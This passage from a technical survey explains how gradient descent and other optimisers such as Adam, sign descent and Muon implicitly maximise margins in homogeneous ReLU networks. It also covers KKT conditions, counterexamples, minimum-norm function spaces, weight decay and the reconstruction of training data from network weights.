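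A more general theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights θ by a positive number c multiplies the output Φ(θ; x) by c^L. ReLU networks have this property if they have no skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, and no biases after the first layer. L is then the number of layers. With one hidden layer, L is 2, so doubling every weight and bias multiplies the output by four. The earlier example relu(x1) + relu(x2) − 1 isn't homogeneous, because doubling its weights and biases multiplies the relu terms by four but the constant only by two.

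Scaling the weights of a homogeneous network leaves its decision boundary unchanged, as in the linear case. The parameter-space margin removes the effect of scale:

γ(θ) = minₙ yₙΦ(θ; xₙ) / ‖θ‖^L

Here yₙ is the label of example n, +1 or −1. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, call this quantity the normalised margin and studied how it changes under gradient flow. They assumed a homogeneous network, an exponential or logistic loss, and a time at which the total training loss is below the loss of a single example with score zero, which is 1 for the exponential loss and log 2 for the logistic loss. A single misclassified example would raise the total above this threshold, so from then on the network classifies every training example correctly.

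Under these assumptions the loss goes to zero and the weights grow without limit. Lyu and Li proved that every direction the weights keep returning to is that of a KKT point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yₙΦ(θ; xₙ) ≥ 1 for every n

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. The problem is equivalent to maximising the margin γ, because weights in a direction with a larger margin can be smaller and still give a lowest score of 1.

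In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that the weights settle on a single direction, which earlier work had not shown. Lyu and Li had built a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles for ever instead of settling. Ji and Telgarsky exclude such cases with a technical condition that standard network layers meet. Their theorem requires no particular width or initialisation.

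The proof centres on a smoothed margin, log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L for the exponential loss, which approaches γ as the weights grow. Lyu and Li split the movement of θ into a part that lengthens it and a part that turns it. They showed that once the loss falls below the threshold, the smoothed margin never decreases, and it rises whenever θ turns. Since the smoothed margin has an upper limit, the turning must die down, and the points where it does are approximately KKT points.

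### The KKT conditions

For the problem above there are four conditions, with one number λₙ for each training example:

- Stationarity: θ = Σₙ λₙ yₙ ∇Φ(θ; xₙ), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The weights are a combination of the directions in which each example's score rises fastest.
- Primal feasibility: yₙΦ(θ; xₙ) ≥ 1. Every example is on the correct side with a score of at least 1.
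- Dual feasibility: λₙ ≥ 0. An example can contribute to the weights only in the direction that raises its own score.
- Complementary slackness: λₙ = 0 unless yₙΦ(θ; xₙ) = 1. Only examples with exactly the minimum score contribute.

For a linear classifier, ∇Φ is xₙ, and the KKT conditions reduce to w being a non-negative combination of support vectors. The linear problem is convex, so any point that satisfies these conditions is the global optimum. In a ReLU network, the scores are not convex in the weights, and a KKT point may not even be a local optimum.

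Lyu and Li also describe the limit as a linear classifier. It uses the gradients ∇Φ(θ; xₙ) at the limiting weights as fixed features of the examples, and the network's own weights give the maximum margin among all linear classifiers on those features. But the features depend on the limiting weights, so one cannot use this description to predict which features, and hence which regions, training will produce.

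### A network that does not maximise its margin

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two hidden neurons and two training points in which margin maximization fails. The network is v₁·relu(w₁·x) + v₂·relu(w₂·x), without biases. The points are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled positive. Suppose that at the start of training the first neuron is active on both points and v₁ > 0, while the second neuron is active on neither.

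The second neuron's gradient is zero on both points, so its weights never change. Only the first neuron raises the two scores, and its weight vector turns towards (0, 1), the only direction that raises them equally. As the first neuron's weights grow, the second neuron's share of the total weight falls towards zero. Scaled to give both points a score of 1, the limit is w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2, with w₂ and v₂ both zero. Its squared norm is 4 + 4 = 8.

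This limit satisfies the KKT conditions with λ = 2 for each point, but it isn't a local optimum. Tilting the first neuron to w₁ = (0.01, 1.96) keeps the score of (1, ¼) at 1 and lowers that of (−1, ¼) to 0.96. The second neuron can supply the missing 0.04 with weights of size about 0.2. The squared norm falls to about 7.92, and smaller tilts also reduce it. The KKT conditions don't rule this out because they are first-order, while the reduction is proportional to the square of the distance moved in weight space.

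A much better solution assigns one data point to each neuron. Each weight vector then lies in the direction of its own data point, and the squared norm is only 3.88. As the two data points approach opposite directions, the disadvantage of the trained solution grows without bound. Vardi and colleagues note that standard initialisation produces this kind of start with constant probability. For these data points the probability is only about 0.6% with Gaussian initial weights, so the example refutes a general guarantee but doesn't show that failures are common.

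They also found settings in which the limit is an optimum:

| Network | Condition at the limit | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear activations, any depth | none | global optimum |
| One hidden layer, linear activations, no shared weights | no hidden neuron has all-zero incoming weights | global optimum |
| One hidden layer, ReLU, no shared weights | every hidden neuron has a non-zero input on every example | local optimum, not always global |
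| One hidden layer, ReLU, convolutional | the same | none, even locally |
| Two or more hidden layers, ReLU, sparse weights | the same | none, even locally |

For ReLU networks, the condition means that no region border of the limiting network passes through a training point. The counterexample violates it because the second neuron's weights vanish in the limit, so its input is zero on both points. Deeper ReLU networks that meet the condition have a weaker guarantee, that no small change to a single layer improves the solution.

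### Parameter-space and input-space margins

Even a global optimum would maximise the parameter-space margin, and the decision boundary's distance from the data is a different quantity. This distance is the input-space margin. Let β be the fastest rate at which the output of the network with weights θ/‖θ‖ can change as the input moves. The score has to fall to zero before the input reaches the boundary, so

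distance from xₙ to the boundary ≥ yₙΦ(θ/‖θ‖; xₙ) / β

For a linear classifier without a constant term β is exactly 1, and the two margins are equal. In a ReLU network β depends on the weights. The counterexample shows how much difference this can make:

| | Limit of training | One neuron per point |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of the weights | 8 | 3.88 |
| Parameter-space margin | 0.125 | 0.258 |
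| β | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Distance from each point to where the output reaches zero | 0.25 | 1.03 |

From the first solution to the second, the parameter-space margin about doubles and β halves, so the distance quadruples. If β instead rises as fast as the parameter-space margin during training, the inequality guarantees no extra distance, and the boundary can still pass close to the data.

### Margins in trained networks

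Lyu and Li measured the parameter-space margin of a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST. They calculated it by dividing the lowest score by the product of the layers' norms. They raised the step size as the loss fell to speed up convergence, and needed special numerical methods to represent the tiny losses.

| Epochs | Training loss | Parameter-space margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
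| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The margin grew about twentyfold, as the theory predicts, but test accuracy didn't improve. With an ordinary fixed step size, the margin reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs, so normal training doesn't achieve most of this growth.

Lyu and Li found that longer training moved the boundary away from both training and test images. They tested this with an attack that searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image. But between epochs 935 and 10,000, the margin grew by a factor of 2.6 while robustness to changes of some sizes improved little or not at all. Lyu and Li suggest that β was also changing. The gains in robustness resemble the delayed robustness that Humayun and colleagues observed, although many of those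 experiments used Adam, which this theorem doesn't cover.

Ji and Telgarsky trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons on simple two-dimensional data. Its output surface kept changing after the network had classified every point correctly, and ended far from the maximum-margin solution of the kernel regime. *Position* (2026) proposes a more direct test for complex models. Once the training error reaches zero, the test is to track the margin in the features of the last hidden layer and the angle between the final classifier and the SVM solution on those features.

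### Recovering training images from the weights

The stationarity condition ties a network's weights to particular training examples. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, tested it by solving the equation in reverse. They took the weights θ as known and searched for inputs xₙ and coefficients λₙ that make

‖θ − Σₙ λₙ yₙ ∇Φ(θ; xₙ)‖²

as small as possible, with a penalty on negative λₙ. They started from random inputs and used at least twice as many as the training set contained, half with each label. Only examples with the minimum score can come back, because all others have λₙ = 0.

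They first tried 20 points on a circle with alternating labels. Starting from 100 random points, the search recovered all 20, with some noise. They then trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 500 images, to separate odd from even digits in MNIST or animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. Many of the reconstructed images closely matched real training images. For CIFAR-10 the equation has about 4 million components, one per weight, and 1,000 candidate images have about 3 million pixel values, so there are more equations than unknowns.

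This is good evidence that the networks' weights approximately satisfied the stationarity condition after a finite amount of training. But Haim and colleagues chose the conditions to suit the theorem. They left out biases after the first layer, made the initial first-layer weights very small, and ran full-batch gradient descent for a million epochs.

*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) later extended the method to more than two classes, and *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended it to weight decay and other losses. For networks near the kernel regime, *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) describes a variant that needs the initial weights as well as the final ones. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), such reconstructions have worked only with training sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly with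 simple fully connected networks. *ImpMIA* uses the KKT conditions for an easier task, picking out the training examples from a given pool of candidates.

The equations don't always identify the data. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) defines a KKT set as any set of inputs that solves the equations for the given weights, and the true training set need not be the only one. In the two-neuron counterexample, the points (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼) solve the equations with λ = 2 each. The single point (0, ¼) also solves them, with λ = 4. So the limiting weights are compatible with either dataset. Haim and colleagues recovered real images in experiments, but the theorem alone doesn't imply that result.

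### Networks and algorithms outside the theorem

Most practical networks have biases or skip connections, so they are not homogeneous, but some experiments suggest that the behaviour extends to them. Lyu and Li found that the margin also grew in convolutional networks with biases in every layer. Ji and Telgarsky found that the margins of CIFAR-10 examples stabilised in a DenseNet, an image classifier with both biases and skip connections, much as they did in a homogeneous network. However, the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) still described the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks as not well understood.

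*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the result on growing margins to near-homogeneous networks, whose departure from exact scaling stays within a polynomial bound. This is plausible because such a departure can matter less as the weights grow. In a network with one hidden layer, for example, doubling all the parameters multiplies the main part of the output by four but a constant added to the output by only two. The proof corrects the smoothed margin for the departure and shows that the corrected margin increases under gradient flow. It requires the training loss to be small enough relative to the departure, so it may apply only later in training than the original theorem.

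Lyu and Li proved their result for ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, but they needed smooth activations for gradient descent with finite steps. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, removed this requirement for stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size. They treat the changing direction of the weights as a noisy, step-by-step approximation to a flow that increases the margin. The noise dies away as training continues, and the direction approaches the set of KKT points. Their proof assumes that the parameter-space margin eventually stays above some positive value, so it doesn't explain how training first comes to fit the data. Other optimisers can favour margins defined using a different norm of the weights, as *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural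 Networks* (2026) describes.

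## Which functions can be built with the smallest weights

The margin problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1. Many settings of the weights can produce the same function, so we measure each function by the smallest total weight with which a network can produce it. If we know which functions need little total weight, we can tell what kind of decision boundary small weights lead to.

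### One input and one hidden layer

Savarese, Evron and colleagues calculated the smallest weights needed to build a given function with a network that has one input and one hidden layer of unlimited width (*How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, 2019). They measured the size of the weights as half the sum of their squares, excluding the biases.

A single neuron v·relu(wx + b) has one region border, at x = −b/w, and the slope there changes by v|w|. If we multiply w and b by a positive number c and divide v by c, the neuron computes the same function, but its cost becomes

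½(c²w² + v²/c²) ≥ |v||w|

The inequality holds because half the sum of two numbers' squares is never less than their product. The two sides are equal when the incoming and outgoing weights have the same size. For example, w = 8 and v = ½ change the slope by 4, as do w = 2 and v = 2, but half the sum of squares is about 32 for the first pair and 4 for the second.

A balanced neuron therefore costs exactly as much as the size of its slope change. Adding up the neurons gives the total change of slope, which is ∫|f''(x)| dx for a smooth function. The full result has a second term:

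cost of f = max( ∫|f''(x)| dx, |f'(−∞) + f'(+∞)| )

Here f'(−∞) and f'(+∞) are the slopes at the far left and far right. This term is needed for functions such as f(x) = x, whose slope never changes. A ReLU network has to build this function as relu(x) − relu(−x), which has a total weight size of 2, and the slopes at the two ends also add up to 2.

### Four points with several cheapest fits

Suppose we want a function through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The average slope is 0 between the first two points and 2 between the last two, so every fit has a total slope change of at least 2. At least three fits achieve this minimum:

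| Fit | Region borders | Cost | f(1.5) | Where f = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu(x − 1) + relu(x − 2) | x = 1 and x = 2 | 2 | 0.5 | x = 1.25 |
| 2·relu(x − 1.5) | x = 1.5 | 2 | 0 | x = 1.625 |
| 0 up to x = 1, then (x − 1)² up to x = 2, then 2x − 3 | spread from 1 to 2 | 2 | 0.25 | x = 1.5 |

The third fit needs infinitely many neurons, but its weights are no larger overall than those of the other fits, because the overall size of the weights depends only on the function's total change of slope. If we turned these functions into classifiers that predict the positive class when the output exceeds 0.25, the last column would give their decision boundaries, and minimizing the weights would not favor any one of these boundaries.

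Savarese and colleagues proved that joining neighbouring points with straight lines fits them with the smallest possible weights, if the slopes beyond the end points are right. Other functions can usually fit the points with equally small weights. They trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons on ten points, with a small penalty on the weights. The weights of both networks reached the minimum size of 4.35, but the networks computed different functions.

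### Counting the biases

Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, showed that the tie disappears if the cost includes the biases. The balancing step is the same as before, except that the incoming weights now include b, so a balanced neuron costs |v|√(w² + b²). If its border is at x = t, then b = −wt and the cost is |v||w|√(1 + t²). A slope change now costs its size multiplied by √(1 + t²), and the total is

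∫ √(1 + x²) |f''(x)| dx

The formula assumes that the network can add a straight line a₀x + b₀ for free, but none of the three fits uses one. The costs are now:

- √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65 with borders at 1 and 2;
- 2√3.25 ≈ 3.61 with one border at 1.5;
- about 3.62 for the curved fit.

The fit with a single border needs the smallest weights because the weighting factor, √(1 + x²), curves upwards. In all three fits, the slope changes add up to 2 and their average position is 1.5. When the weighting factor curves upwards, concentrating the slope change at the average position gives a smaller total than spreading it out.

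This preference depends on where zero lies on the input axis. If we moved all four points 10 units to the right, the single border would still need smaller weights, but the difference would shrink from about 0.045 to about 0.0002, because √(1 + x²) is almost straight far from zero.

Boursier and Flammarion proved that, when the biases count towards the size of the weights, the fit with the smallest weights is unique and has at most one border between neighbouring data points. It also has the fewest borders of any fit, unless six or more consecutive points lie on a stretch where the line joining them keeps bending the same way. With 35 points on such a stretch, a fit needs only 17 borders, but the smallest-weight fit seems able to have almost 34. Counting the biases therefore often leads to few borders, but not always the fewest.

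Earlier studies of the fits with the smallest weights, including one by Parhi and Nowak, left biases out of the penalty. When biases aren't penalized, some of these fits have the fewest possible borders and others have infinitely many.

### Several inputs

With several inputs, a neuron's border is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional hyperplane that runs across the whole input space. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the slope-change cost to this case, again leaving out the biases and allowing a free linear term. They used the Radon transform, which medical scanners invert to reconstruct images. It replaces f by its integrals over all hyperplanes:

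Rf(w, b) = the integral of f over the hyperplane w·x = b, where w has length 1

For d inputs, the minimum weight size needed to build f is roughly the total size of the (d + 1)th derivative of Rf with respect to b. With one input, each hyperplane is a single point, so Rf is f itself and the minimum is again the total size of f''. The expression is exact for smooth functions and odd d, and Ongie and colleagues give a more general definition for the other cases.

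The function relu(1 − |x1| − |x2|) is a pyramid that rises to 1 at the origin and is zero outside a square. Its creases stop at the edges of the pyramid, but each neuron in a single hidden layer creates a crease along an infinite line. Networks with one hidden layer can approximate the pyramid, but their weights grow without limit as the approximation improves. Ongie and colleagues proved this for general piecewise linear functions that are zero outside a bounded area. With a second hidden layer, finite weights are enough to build the pyramid, because the outer relu can cut off the creases made by the first layer.

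A network with one hidden layer can represent smooth bumps with a finite weight penalty, but for a fixed height the penalty grows as 1/ε as the radius ε shrinks. If the network has to fit one mislabelled example in the middle of the other class, a very small island around that example therefore incurs a large penalty. Keeping the weights small discourages such sharply localised changes in the decision boundary, although the boundary still has to fit the example.

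Finding the function that fits a given dataset with the smallest weights is harder. Boursier and Flammarion describe this as very challenging for several inputs, even where there is a formula for how large the weights must be to build a given function.

### Classification with wide networks

For classification with one input, Boursier and Flammarion's sparsity result holds without any condition on the data. If the straight-line term isn't counted in the size of the weights, any function that gives every example a score of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights also has the fewest region borders.

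Having few region borders doesn't settle where the decision boundary goes. Suppose there is a negative example at −1 and a positive one at 1. If straight lines are free, every sufficiently steep line that crosses zero between the examples has cost zero, so the decision boundary can lie anywhere between them. If the network has to pay for the line and for its biases, the cheapest function is

f(x) = ½·relu(x + 1) − ½·relu(1 − x)

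This function needs weights of total size √2 ≈ 1.41, whereas f(x) = x needs 2. It equals x between the two training points, so the decision boundary is halfway between them. Its region borders lie on the training points, whereas Humayun and colleagues saw region borders migrate away from the training points in deeper networks.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, asked whether training reaches functions that can be built with small weights even without a penalty on the weights. They measured each function by its variation norm. For ReLU networks, this is the smallest sum of absolute output weights among all networks that compute the function, once each neuron is rescaled so that its incoming weights and bias form a vector of length 1. Up to a constant factor, the norm equals the weight cost with biases included.

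Chizat and Bach proved that gradient flow on a logistic-type loss can reach the largest possible margin for a given variation norm. This is a global optimum, whereas Lyu and Li's theorem for homogeneous networks guarantees only a KKT point. Chizat and Bach get the stronger guarantee by assuming infinitely many hidden neurons whose initial weights cover every direction, so if some direction would improve the margin, a neuron can grow in it. The two-neuron counterexample of Vardi and colleagues lacked such a neuron.

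The theorem has three important limits:

- It assumes that the direction of the weights converges, which remains unproved in this setting.
- It requires a smooth activation such as the squared ReLU. Chizat and Bach have a version for ordinary ReLU, but they call one of its assumptions "arguably too strong".
- It doesn't say how many neurons or how much training time a real network needs.

The experiments used ordinary ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons. The training data were clusters of points placed on a grid in the plane, with a random class for each cluster. Training both layers produced decision boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer, with the hidden layer fixed at its random initial weights, produced smooth boundaries.

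The difference comes from the two norms. Training only the output layer maximises the margin relative to the sum of squared output weights. Replacing one output weight of 2 with two output weights of 1 on similar neurons lowers that sum from 4 to 2, so the solution spreads over many neurons and the bends blur together. The variation norm adds absolute values, which give 2 in both cases, so spreading does not lower it and solutions with a few distinct bends can be optimal.

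Chizat and Bach also added inputs that carried no information about the class. With more inputs, networks with both layers trained made fewer test errors than those with only the output layer trained. This fits their theory, in which the variation-norm margin can stay large if a projection onto a few dimensions separates the classes well.

### Deep networks and low-rank features

Depth changes the balancing step. If a signal passes through a chain of L weights whose product is s, the sum of their squares is smallest when all the weights are equal, and that minimum is L·s^(2/L). For L = 2, the minimum is 4 for one chain with product 2, and the total is also 4 for two chains with product 1 each. For L = 10, the single chain's minimum is about 11.5 and the two chains' total is 20. Savarese and colleagues found the same 2/L power for many deep ReLU networks running in parallel, so greater depth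 favours using fewer of these networks.

In an ordinary deep network, neurons share their connections, and the corresponding quantity is the rank of the features, the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary. Patel and Montúfar credit Jacot with connecting this rank to the size of the weights needed to build a function. A rough calculation shows why they should be connected. To pass k independent numbers through an additional layer unchanged, a network needs about k weights of size 1. In a very deep network, these weights make up most of the total, so a function that needs only a few numbers in its middle layers can be built with a small total weight.

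Low rank restricts the shape of the decision boundary. If a network keeps only the number u·x from its input x, all inputs with the same u·x get the same prediction, so the boundary consists of flat pieces perpendicular to u. The size of the weights needed to build a function does not determine which u training will find when several directions separate the classes.

Savarese and colleagues trained networks with two, three and four hidden layers on their ten-point dataset and saw no change in the kind of function the networks learned. They call this evidence anecdotal. A network with one input variable is also a poor test for an effect of rank, since its features can't vary in more than one direction around a given point.

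### Regression without a penalty

Unlike the logistic loss, the squared loss used in regression can reach zero at finite weights. The gradient is then zero, and training stops even if another fit has smaller weights.

Whether training reaches the minimum-norm fit, the one with the smallest weights, depends on the data. Boursier and colleagues showed in 2022 that gradient flow from small initial weights reaches it when the training inputs are exactly perpendicular. For worst-case data, Vardi and Shamir showed in 2021 that no general rule of this kind describes even a single ReLU neuron. Boursier and Flammarion cite a case in which training reaches a fit with the fewest borders instead of the minimum-norm fit.

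Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied the range between these extremes. High-dimensional random inputs are nearly perpendicular, which makes the training process tractable. Their larger model has two neurons and no biases:

h(x) = relu(w₊·x) − relu(w₋·x)

Training changes w₊ and w₋ but leaves the output weights at 1 and −1. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the theorem requires the input dimension d to be at least a large constant times n², where n is the number of examples. The initial weights must also be small, and both neurons must be active on every example at the start.

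Under these conditions, one neuron soon fits all the positive labels and becomes inactive on the negative examples, and the other does the reverse. After that, each neuron performs ordinary linear regression on the examples it fits.

The final weights are close to the minimum-norm weights but not equal to them. With high probability, the distance is of order √(n/‖λ‖₁), where n is the number of training examples and ‖λ‖₁ is the total variance of the inputs. If each of the d input coordinates has variance 1, this is √(n/d), which for fixed n falls tenfold when d rises from 100,000 to 10 million.

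A small example shows why the trained weights can end up away from the minimum-norm solution. Let the inputs be (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label −1, and start both neurons close to zero. A gradient step of size 0.5 moves the first neuron's weights, w₊, to about (0.5, −0.5). This neuron is now inactive on (0, 1), so later steps raise its first weight to 1 but never correct the second. It ends near (1, −0.5), while the minimum-norm solution is (1, 0). The error shrinks with smaller steps, which agrees with the result for gradient flow on perpendicular inputs.

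In this example, the minimum-norm solution and the one found by gradient descent both fit the labels perfectly. The border of the minimum-norm neuron passes exactly through (0, 1), while gradient descent leaves that point well inside the inactive region.

The distance shrinks in absolute terms as the dimension grows, but not necessarily as a fraction of the weights' length, because the minimum-norm weights can shrink too. Their length is of order √(n/‖λ‖₁) when the inputs are nearly perpendicular and the numbers of positive and negative labels are similar.

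The requirement on the initial weights matters too. In the single-neuron version, Lai and colleagues found that if the neuron started out inactive on a positive example, it stayed inactive on it, and training stopped at a local minimum that didn't fit that example. In a network with many neurons, at least one is more likely to be active on each example, but their analysis covers at most two neurons.

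### Explicit weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the objective, so the preference for functions that can be built with small weights no longer depends on the training algorithm. Savarese and colleagues proved that minimising the loss plus λ times this penalty gives the same functions as minimising the loss plus λ times the smallest penalty of any network that represents the function. This holds for finite networks with more hidden neurons than data points. The result describes the global minimum of the penalised loss, which gradient descent may not find because the problem isn't convex in the weights.

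For classification, weight decay also stops the weights from growing without limit, because beyond some size the penalty rises faster than the loss falls. With a very small λ this size is large, so the examples with the lowest scores dominate the loss and the best function approaches a maximum-margin one. A larger λ gives the other examples more influence and can move the boundary away from the maximum-margin one.

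The learned function also depends on which parameters the penalty covers. Boursier and Flammarion trained networks with 200 hidden neurons and λ = 0.001 on a small one-input dataset. When they penalised the biases, the final function had two borders, the fewest that could fit the data. When they left the biases unpenalised, the borders were scattered and the function was almost smooth in places.

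But with small initial weights, both versions gave functions with few borders. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to the implicit bias of gradient descent, which updates weights and biases in the same way and so can favour small biases even without a penalty.

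## How the choice of optimiser changes which boundary is found

So far, the size of a network's weights has mostly meant the sum of their squares. Gradient descent favours solutions that are small in this sense because the size of its steps is defined in the same way. Other optimisers use other definitions, so they increase a different margin.

### Steepest descent

At each step, a steepest descent algorithm moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length. A norm, which is a rule for measuring the length of a vector, defines the step length. Three norms give three familiar algorithms:

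- With the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, the best direction is the negative gradient. This is gradient descent.
- With the max norm, only the largest change to any weight counts. Moving the other weights just as far costs nothing extra, so every weight moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This is sign descent.
- With the sum of absolute changes, the best use of the allowance is to spend all of it on the weight with the largest gradient. This is coordinate descent.

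Suppose we train a linear classifier w·x, starting from w = 0, on (2, 1) labelled positive and (−2, −1) labelled negative. Multiplying each point by its label gives (2, 1) both times, so the negative gradient always points along (2, 1). Gradient descent moves w in that direction, sign descent adds equal amounts to both weights, and coordinate descent changes only the first weight.

| Algorithm | Direction of w | Decision boundary | Class of (1, −1.5) | Class of (1, −3) |
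|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2x1 + x2 = 0 | positive | negative |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | x1 + x2 = 0 | negative | negative |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | x1 = 0 | positive | positive |

All three classify the training points correctly and can bring the loss as close to zero as we like. But each has the largest margin only when we divide the score by its own norm:

| Algorithm | Score ÷ Euclidean norm | Score ÷ largest weight | Score ÷ sum of absolute weights |
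|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2.24 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Sign descent | 2.12 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Coordinate descent | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A sign descent step of length 1 raises the score by 3, the most that any step of that length can. After T such steps, the score is 3T and the weights have length at most T, so the ratio of score to length is 3. The same argument gives 2.24 for gradient descent and 2 for coordinate descent.

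For a linear classifier, these ratios are also distances from the data to the boundary. Dividing by the largest weight gives the distance measured as the sum of the changes to all the input coordinates. Dividing by the sum of absolute weights gives the distance measured as the largest change to any one coordinate. Coordinate descent therefore places the boundary as far as possible from the data by the second distance, which is the relevant one for the PGD attacks described earlier because they limit the change to each pixel.

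### The theorem for homogeneous networks

*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends Lyu and Li's theorem from gradient flow to steepest descent with any norm. The other assumptions stay the same, including infinitely small steps. The smoothed margin is now defined with the algorithm's norm, and it never decreases once the training loss is low enough.

The proof compares how fast log(1/loss) and ‖θ‖^L grow, where θ is the weight vector and L is the network's degree of homogeneity. The ratio of the first to the second is the smoothed margin. In a homogeneous network, lengthening θ without changing its direction raises log(1/loss) by at least as large a fraction as it raises ‖θ‖^L. The steepest direction lowers the loss at least as fast as lengthening θ does and can't increase the norm any faster, so the smoothed margin can't fall.

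Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that the direction of the weights approaches KKT points of the margin problem for that norm. These points may not be optimal, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that sign descent ends with a larger max-norm margin than gradient descent. In their experiments with small networks, though, each algorithm achieved the largest margin in its own norm.

### Adam

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient g and a running average v of its square:

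m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η·m/√v

If the gradient changes slowly, m is close to g and √v is close to the absolute value of g. Each weight then moves by about η in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, as in sign descent.

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam reaches the largest possible max-norm margin for a linear classifier on separable data. Their theorem covers full-batch training with β₁ ≤ β₂ and a step size that shrinks to zero slowly enough that the step sizes sum to infinity. It also requires every weight to have a nonzero gradient at the start.

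Adam can approach the maximum margin much faster than gradient descent, which converges only logarithmically. If Adam's step size falls as 1/√t, the gap to the maximum margin is at most of order t^(−1/4), so taking 16 times as many steps halves the bound. Gradient descent is slower because its steps shrink with the gradient, whereas Adam divides by the gradient's size. If Adam's step size falls as 1/t instead, its guaranteed rate is also logarithmic.

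The theorem leaves out a small stability constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that software adds to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, the denominator is nearly the same for every weight and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Wang and colleagues had used this behaviour in 2022 to prove that Adam eventually maximises the Euclidean margin. The two theorems therefore predict different final boundaries for nearly the same algorithm.

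Experiments favour the max-norm result for runs of ordinary length. Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 50 random points in 50 dimensions for a million iterations. From ten datasets, they chose the one on which the two maximum-margin directions differed most. Adam approached the max-norm solution with or without the constant, and gradient descent approached the Euclidean one. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained two-layer networks to distinguish a pair of MNIST digits, Adam first increased the max-norm margin. It reversed and slowly increased the Euclidean margin only after the loss had fallen below about 10⁻⁷, long after accuracy had stopped changing.

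Batch size can also change which boundary Adam finds. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) constructed datasets on which Adam, using one training example per step, converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier. This can happen when every input coordinate is 1 or −1, because the gradient from a single example then has the same absolute size for every weight. As a result, v, which tracks the squared gradient, is also the same for every weight, and dividing by √v changes the length of the step but not its direction. In full-batch training, v tracks the squared gradient of the whole dataset, which can differ from weight to weight.

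Baek and colleagues found that, for general datasets, the margin depends on a norm determined by the data. Signum, which applies sign descent to an average of recent gradients, keeps its max-norm bias at any batch size. Since people usually train networks on small batches, the full-batch theorem may not identify the margin that Adam increases in practice.

### Muon and momentum in smooth networks

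Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of perpendicular components, and the strength of each is a singular value. Muon averages recent gradients and sets every nonzero singular value of the average to 1. If a gradient matrix has components of strength 100 and 1, gradient descent changes the weights 100 times as much along the first, but Muon changes them equally along both. Muon's update is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value.

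Muon and Adam use momentum, an average of past gradients, so they don't follow the current gradient exactly. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* shows that they still approach KKT points of their margin problems. The norm in Muon's problem is the largest spectral norm of any layer, and in Adam's it is the max norm. People often use Muon for the weight matrices and Adam for the other parameters. The norm then also depends on the ratio of the two step sizes, so changing this ratio can change the margin that training favours.

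The results require several assumptions:

- The network is homogeneous and smooth in its weights, as with the squared ReLU.
- Training follows a continuous path, and the step size shrinks faster than t^(1/L − 1) while its total stays infinite. For L = 2, it must shrink faster than 1/√t.
- The direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin. For gradient flow this is a theorem, but for Adam and Muon it remains an assumption.
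- For Adam, v averages over at least as long a period as m, and there is no stability constant.

The step-size condition keeps the important components of the gradient from changing much, relative to their size, over the period that momentum averages, so the average approximates the current gradient well.

For ordinary ReLU networks, the theory needs an extra condition, which holds if each neuron eventually stays active or inactive on each training example, so that region borders stop crossing the training points. This condition appeared to fail in two-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST. Even so, when ReLU and squared-ReLU networks were trained to separate odd from even digits, the optimisers predicted to achieve the largest margins did so. The experiments used a shrinking step size and stopped at a loss of 10⁻⁸, so they test late training under conditions chosen to suit the theory.

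### When spectral descent memorises wrong labels

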